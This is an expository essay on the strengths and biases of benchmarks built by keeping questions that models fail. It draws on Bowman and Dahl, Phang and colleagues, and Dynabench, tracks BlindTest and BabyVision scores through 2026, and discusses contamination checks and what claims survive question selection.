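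Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They point out that any imperfect model would fail a test made up entirely of its own errors.

They also object that selection rewards models for being different from the model used to choose the questions, rather than for being better. For example, a benchmark might start with 1,000 questions and keep only the 200 that model A always fails. Models B and C both score 80% on the full set, but B was trained much like A and fails 100 of those 200, while C fails only 40. B would therefore score 50% on the benchmark and C would score 80%.

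Selection can also remove whole skills from the benchmark. If model A counts well, few counting questions will remain, and it won't detect that a later model counts badly.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured some of these effects with 18 language models and four sets of text questions. They used each model in turn as the "adversary" to choose which questions to remove. The adversary turned every question into a vector, and many simple classifiers, each trained on a different random part of the training data, predicted the answer from that vector. The researchers dropped the questions that enough classifiers got right, then repeated this with new classifiers until few questions qualified for removal. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

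On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The ranking also changed with the choice of adversary. Some of these changes were noise, because the strongest filters left all the scores on MNLI and a similar dataset within about ten points of each other, close enough for a few answers to change a model's rank.

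When Phang and colleagues tested a model on questions filtered by its own base model, it usually fell several places in the ranking, and no model rose. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because it would have made models in the middle of the ranking rise about as often as they fell. Each tested model had its own training run, so the bias extends beyond one copy to others built on the same base.

Stronger adversaries also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, and which may be difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

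The models in this experiment were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the filter was unusually aggressive, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much screening lowers scores on today's visual benchmarks. The bias against models related to the adversary is more likely to affect those benchmarks too, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

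Some filtering barely changes how models rank. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) removed 43% of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and up to 68.9% of ARC, a set of science questions, and the order of the models stayed almost the same. It mainly removed easy and low-quality questions. A question that every model gets right adds the same amount to every score, so removing it cannot change the models' order.

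### The case for

In the same year, *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented the web platform of the same name, which Sheng and colleagues used to build AdVQA. The paper argued for collecting questions against live models because some existing tests had stopped being informative. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, was saturated within a year, and models soon ranked above people on its successor. Yet models that scored over 90% on MNLI and the similar SNLI could not exceed 50% on the later rounds of ANLI, a set of questions of the same type that people had written to fool models.

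Kiela and colleagues argue that the worst case matters more than the average for critical systems that interact with people. If a model reads almost every label correctly but consistently misreads one kind, an ordinary test may contain too few of those labels to reveal the problem.

Choosing questions that models failed also means a test needs fewer of them. Bowman and Dahl, who want larger and harder ordinary tests instead, acknowledge that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes far more data than detecting one from 80% to 81%, and they estimate a hundred times as much. The usual formula for sampling error gives a ratio of about 12, but even 12 times as many questions is expensive when people have to check every answer.

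Dynabench also reports a validated error rate, which is the number of confirmed model errors divided by all the examples that people tried. Across four text tasks, it ranged from 33% to 44%. This is fairer than the score on the surviving questions, which is zero by construction, because it also counts the examples the model got right. However, the examples still come from people trying to fool the model, and more skilled writers would produce a higher rate.

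Kiela and colleagues accept several of the objections. They recommend using several models with different designs so that the questions aren't tailored to one model. *ProactiveBench* (2026), a more recent multimodal test, screened its questions with 22 models from 10 families for this reason. Kiela and colleagues also recommend combining adversarial questions with ordinary ones, preferably collected from natural sources. They admit that no one can account for models that don't exist yet, and can only hope that a varied group of current models is a reasonable substitute.

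The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bowman and Dahl would accept occasional competitions that measure how hard it is to fool each of several systems, alongside an ordinary benchmark. Every model in such a competition faces questions written to fool it, so none benefits from having been absent when the questions were written.

Another option is to select questions that models disagree on, rather than questions they fail. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares filters that keep a question only if its average pass rate across a panel of models falls within a set range. One filter drops questions with a pass rate below 5% or above 95%. This removes many broken questions, but it also removes any sound question that every current model fails, and those may be the most interesting.

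### Two visual tests over time

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) introduced BlindTest, seven tasks with simple shapes. Models had to say, for example, whether two circles touch, how many times two lines cross, or which letter in a word has a red oval around it. Four leading models averaged 58.1%, compared with 24% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 77.8%, and the researchers expected people to score 100%.

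After finding that GPT-4o did well on ordinary eye charts, the researchers chose types of task they expected to be hard. But a program drew the pictures, and nobody removed the ones that models got right. The 58.1% is therefore a fair estimate of accuracy on pictures from that program, and a later rise can't be due to luck in selecting individual pictures.

The title is still an overstatement. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, found the failures useful to know about but objected to calling the models "blind". The study's results support this objection, since many models did much better when the shapes were further apart, and some scored close to 100%.

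By early 2026, BlindTest was nearly solved. Qwen reports a score of 96.9% in its model card for Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. BabyVision, the set of puzzles inspired by tests for children, has been harder. Alibaba Cloud reports two scores for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, with and without a tool for running code. The latest score in the table comes from LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results.

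| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindTest | 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% |
| | Early 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5% |
| | Early 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 96.9% |
| BabyVision | January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% |
| | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B, without code | 43.3% |
| | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B, with code | 52.3% |
| | By June 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 68.5% |

The dates given for BlindTest's later scores are the dates of Qwen's comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025. Different testers may also have used different settings. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that small changes to the markers drawn on pictures, the sample of questions or the technical set-up could completely change results on other visual tests.

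### Why scores rise

Tools account for part of the rise on BabyVision. Qwen3.5-397B needed code to score higher than Gemini 3 Pro Preview had at launch. Kimi's 68.5% may include a similar boost.

Better use of visual information is a plausible cause of the rise in BlindTest scores. In 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained simple probes on the image encoders of two small models and got at least 99.47% accuracy on two of the seven tasks. The encoders had already captured the information needed for those tasks, so later models could have improved without better encoders, by learning to put that information into words.

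Developers may also have trained models on pictures similar to BlindTest's simple drawings, which are easy to generate in large numbers. Qwen3.5-27B made 85% fewer errors on BlindTest than the older and much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, but only 16% fewer on BabyVision without code. Training on simple shapes would produce this pattern, but so would a general improvement if BlindTest is the easier test. Testers could learn more by changing the drawings, for example by replacing the circles with leaves or coins, and checking whether the improvement remains.

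Targeted training doesn't repair every weakness. *VisRes Bench* (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 100,000 images for each type of picture-completion task. The model improved less on blurred pictures, pictures with altered brightness and pictures reduced to edges than on other types. Chen and colleagues' small model also improved only modestly after training on puzzles like BabyVision's.

A model may also have seen the test questions during training. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) checks for this by changing what an image means. For example, if a photograph shows a speed-limit sign, the tester can change the number and ask for the limit again. A model that reads the sign will give the new number, while one that memorised the original answer may give the old one.

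Familiar test material can inflate scores even if the exact questions never leaked. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models gave the same answers to questions about classic visual illusions after an edit had changed the correct answer. High accuracy on the standard illusions therefore often came from recall.

Some tests become outdated quickly because they rely on a single kind of difficulty. Sung and colleagues found that Bamboogle, a set of text questions, had been easier for models than for people since 2022. Most of its questions require combining two facts, such as the second-largest US state and its capital, and they posed little difficulty once models learned to do that.

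### Keeping questions secret or replacing them

Private questions are harder to train on and can reveal that public scores are too high, as Mercor's extension of CharXiv may have done. New questions can have a similar effect. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which has 235 new items written by students, found that commercial models were about 10% ahead of open models that had matched them on existing benchmarks. The open models may have been trained more heavily on older tests, or the new questions may require abilities that those tests don't measure.

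Su and colleagues put HumanSightBench online in November 2026, so anyone can check it for errors by counting the 106 rings or disputing the direction of the fox's gaze. If the dataset were private, readers would have to trust its makers about the wording, the reference answers and the choice of images. But developers can train on the public questions, which will make later improvements harder to interpret. Even private questions can spread, because testers have to send them to a company's servers to test its commercial models.

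One compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and let independent reviewers inspect the rest. Another is to release each set when a new one replaces it, so that outsiders can at least check the old scores.

Replacing the questions makes it harder to compare old and new models. Roboflow, a company that makes computer-vision tools, replaced its Vision Evals benchmark in 2026. Qwen3.5-397B had passed 58.2% of the visual understanding tasks in the old version but has no score on the new one, so a reader can't compare it with a model tested only on the new version. Testers can avoid this by running some older models on each new version or by keeping some questions the same. Kiela and colleagues recommend continuing to use earlier rounds, partly to catch models that lose an ability they once had.

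Renewing the test also costs money. Kiela and colleagues estimate that writing and checking each ANLI question costs about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They expect the cost to rise as models become harder to fool, though the questions may remain useful for longer.

### Which claims survive selection

If GPT-6 Astra answers three times that the fox is looking toward the observer, the failure is real regardless of how Su and colleagues found the question or how many easier ones they discarded. One verified example can disprove the claim that a model never makes a certain kind of mistake, and repeated attempts can show that the mistake wasn't just chance.

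A clear difference between two models' scores shows that one fails more often on the selected questions, provided that neither model was used to select them or is closely related to one that was. It doesn't show that the lower-scoring model sees worse in general, as in the example of models B and C. Testers can check whether it does by selecting questions with a different group of models, or by comparing the two on a random sample of the original candidates. If the same model does better each time, its lead is unlikely to come from the selection.

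Claims of progress are especially prone to error when the older model was used to help choose the questions. In the example based only on luck, a new model no better than the old one would score 80% where the old one scored 0%. The old model has to retake the finished test before anyone can measure the improvement, and even then the test will overrepresent its lasting weaknesses compared with the new model's.

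A model's score on questions selected this way can't be used to estimate its error rate in ordinary use. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6% on HumanSightBench excludes an unknown number of questions that the makers removed after screening them with models. Suppose GPT-6 Astra would have solved 95% of the removed questions. If the makers removed as many as they kept, its score on all the candidates would be about 80%. If they removed three times as many, it would be about 88%.

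Even a score on all the candidate questions would describe only the questions the researchers thought to write. To estimate how often a model answers its users wrongly, testers need a random sample of the images and questions those users submit, including the easy ones.
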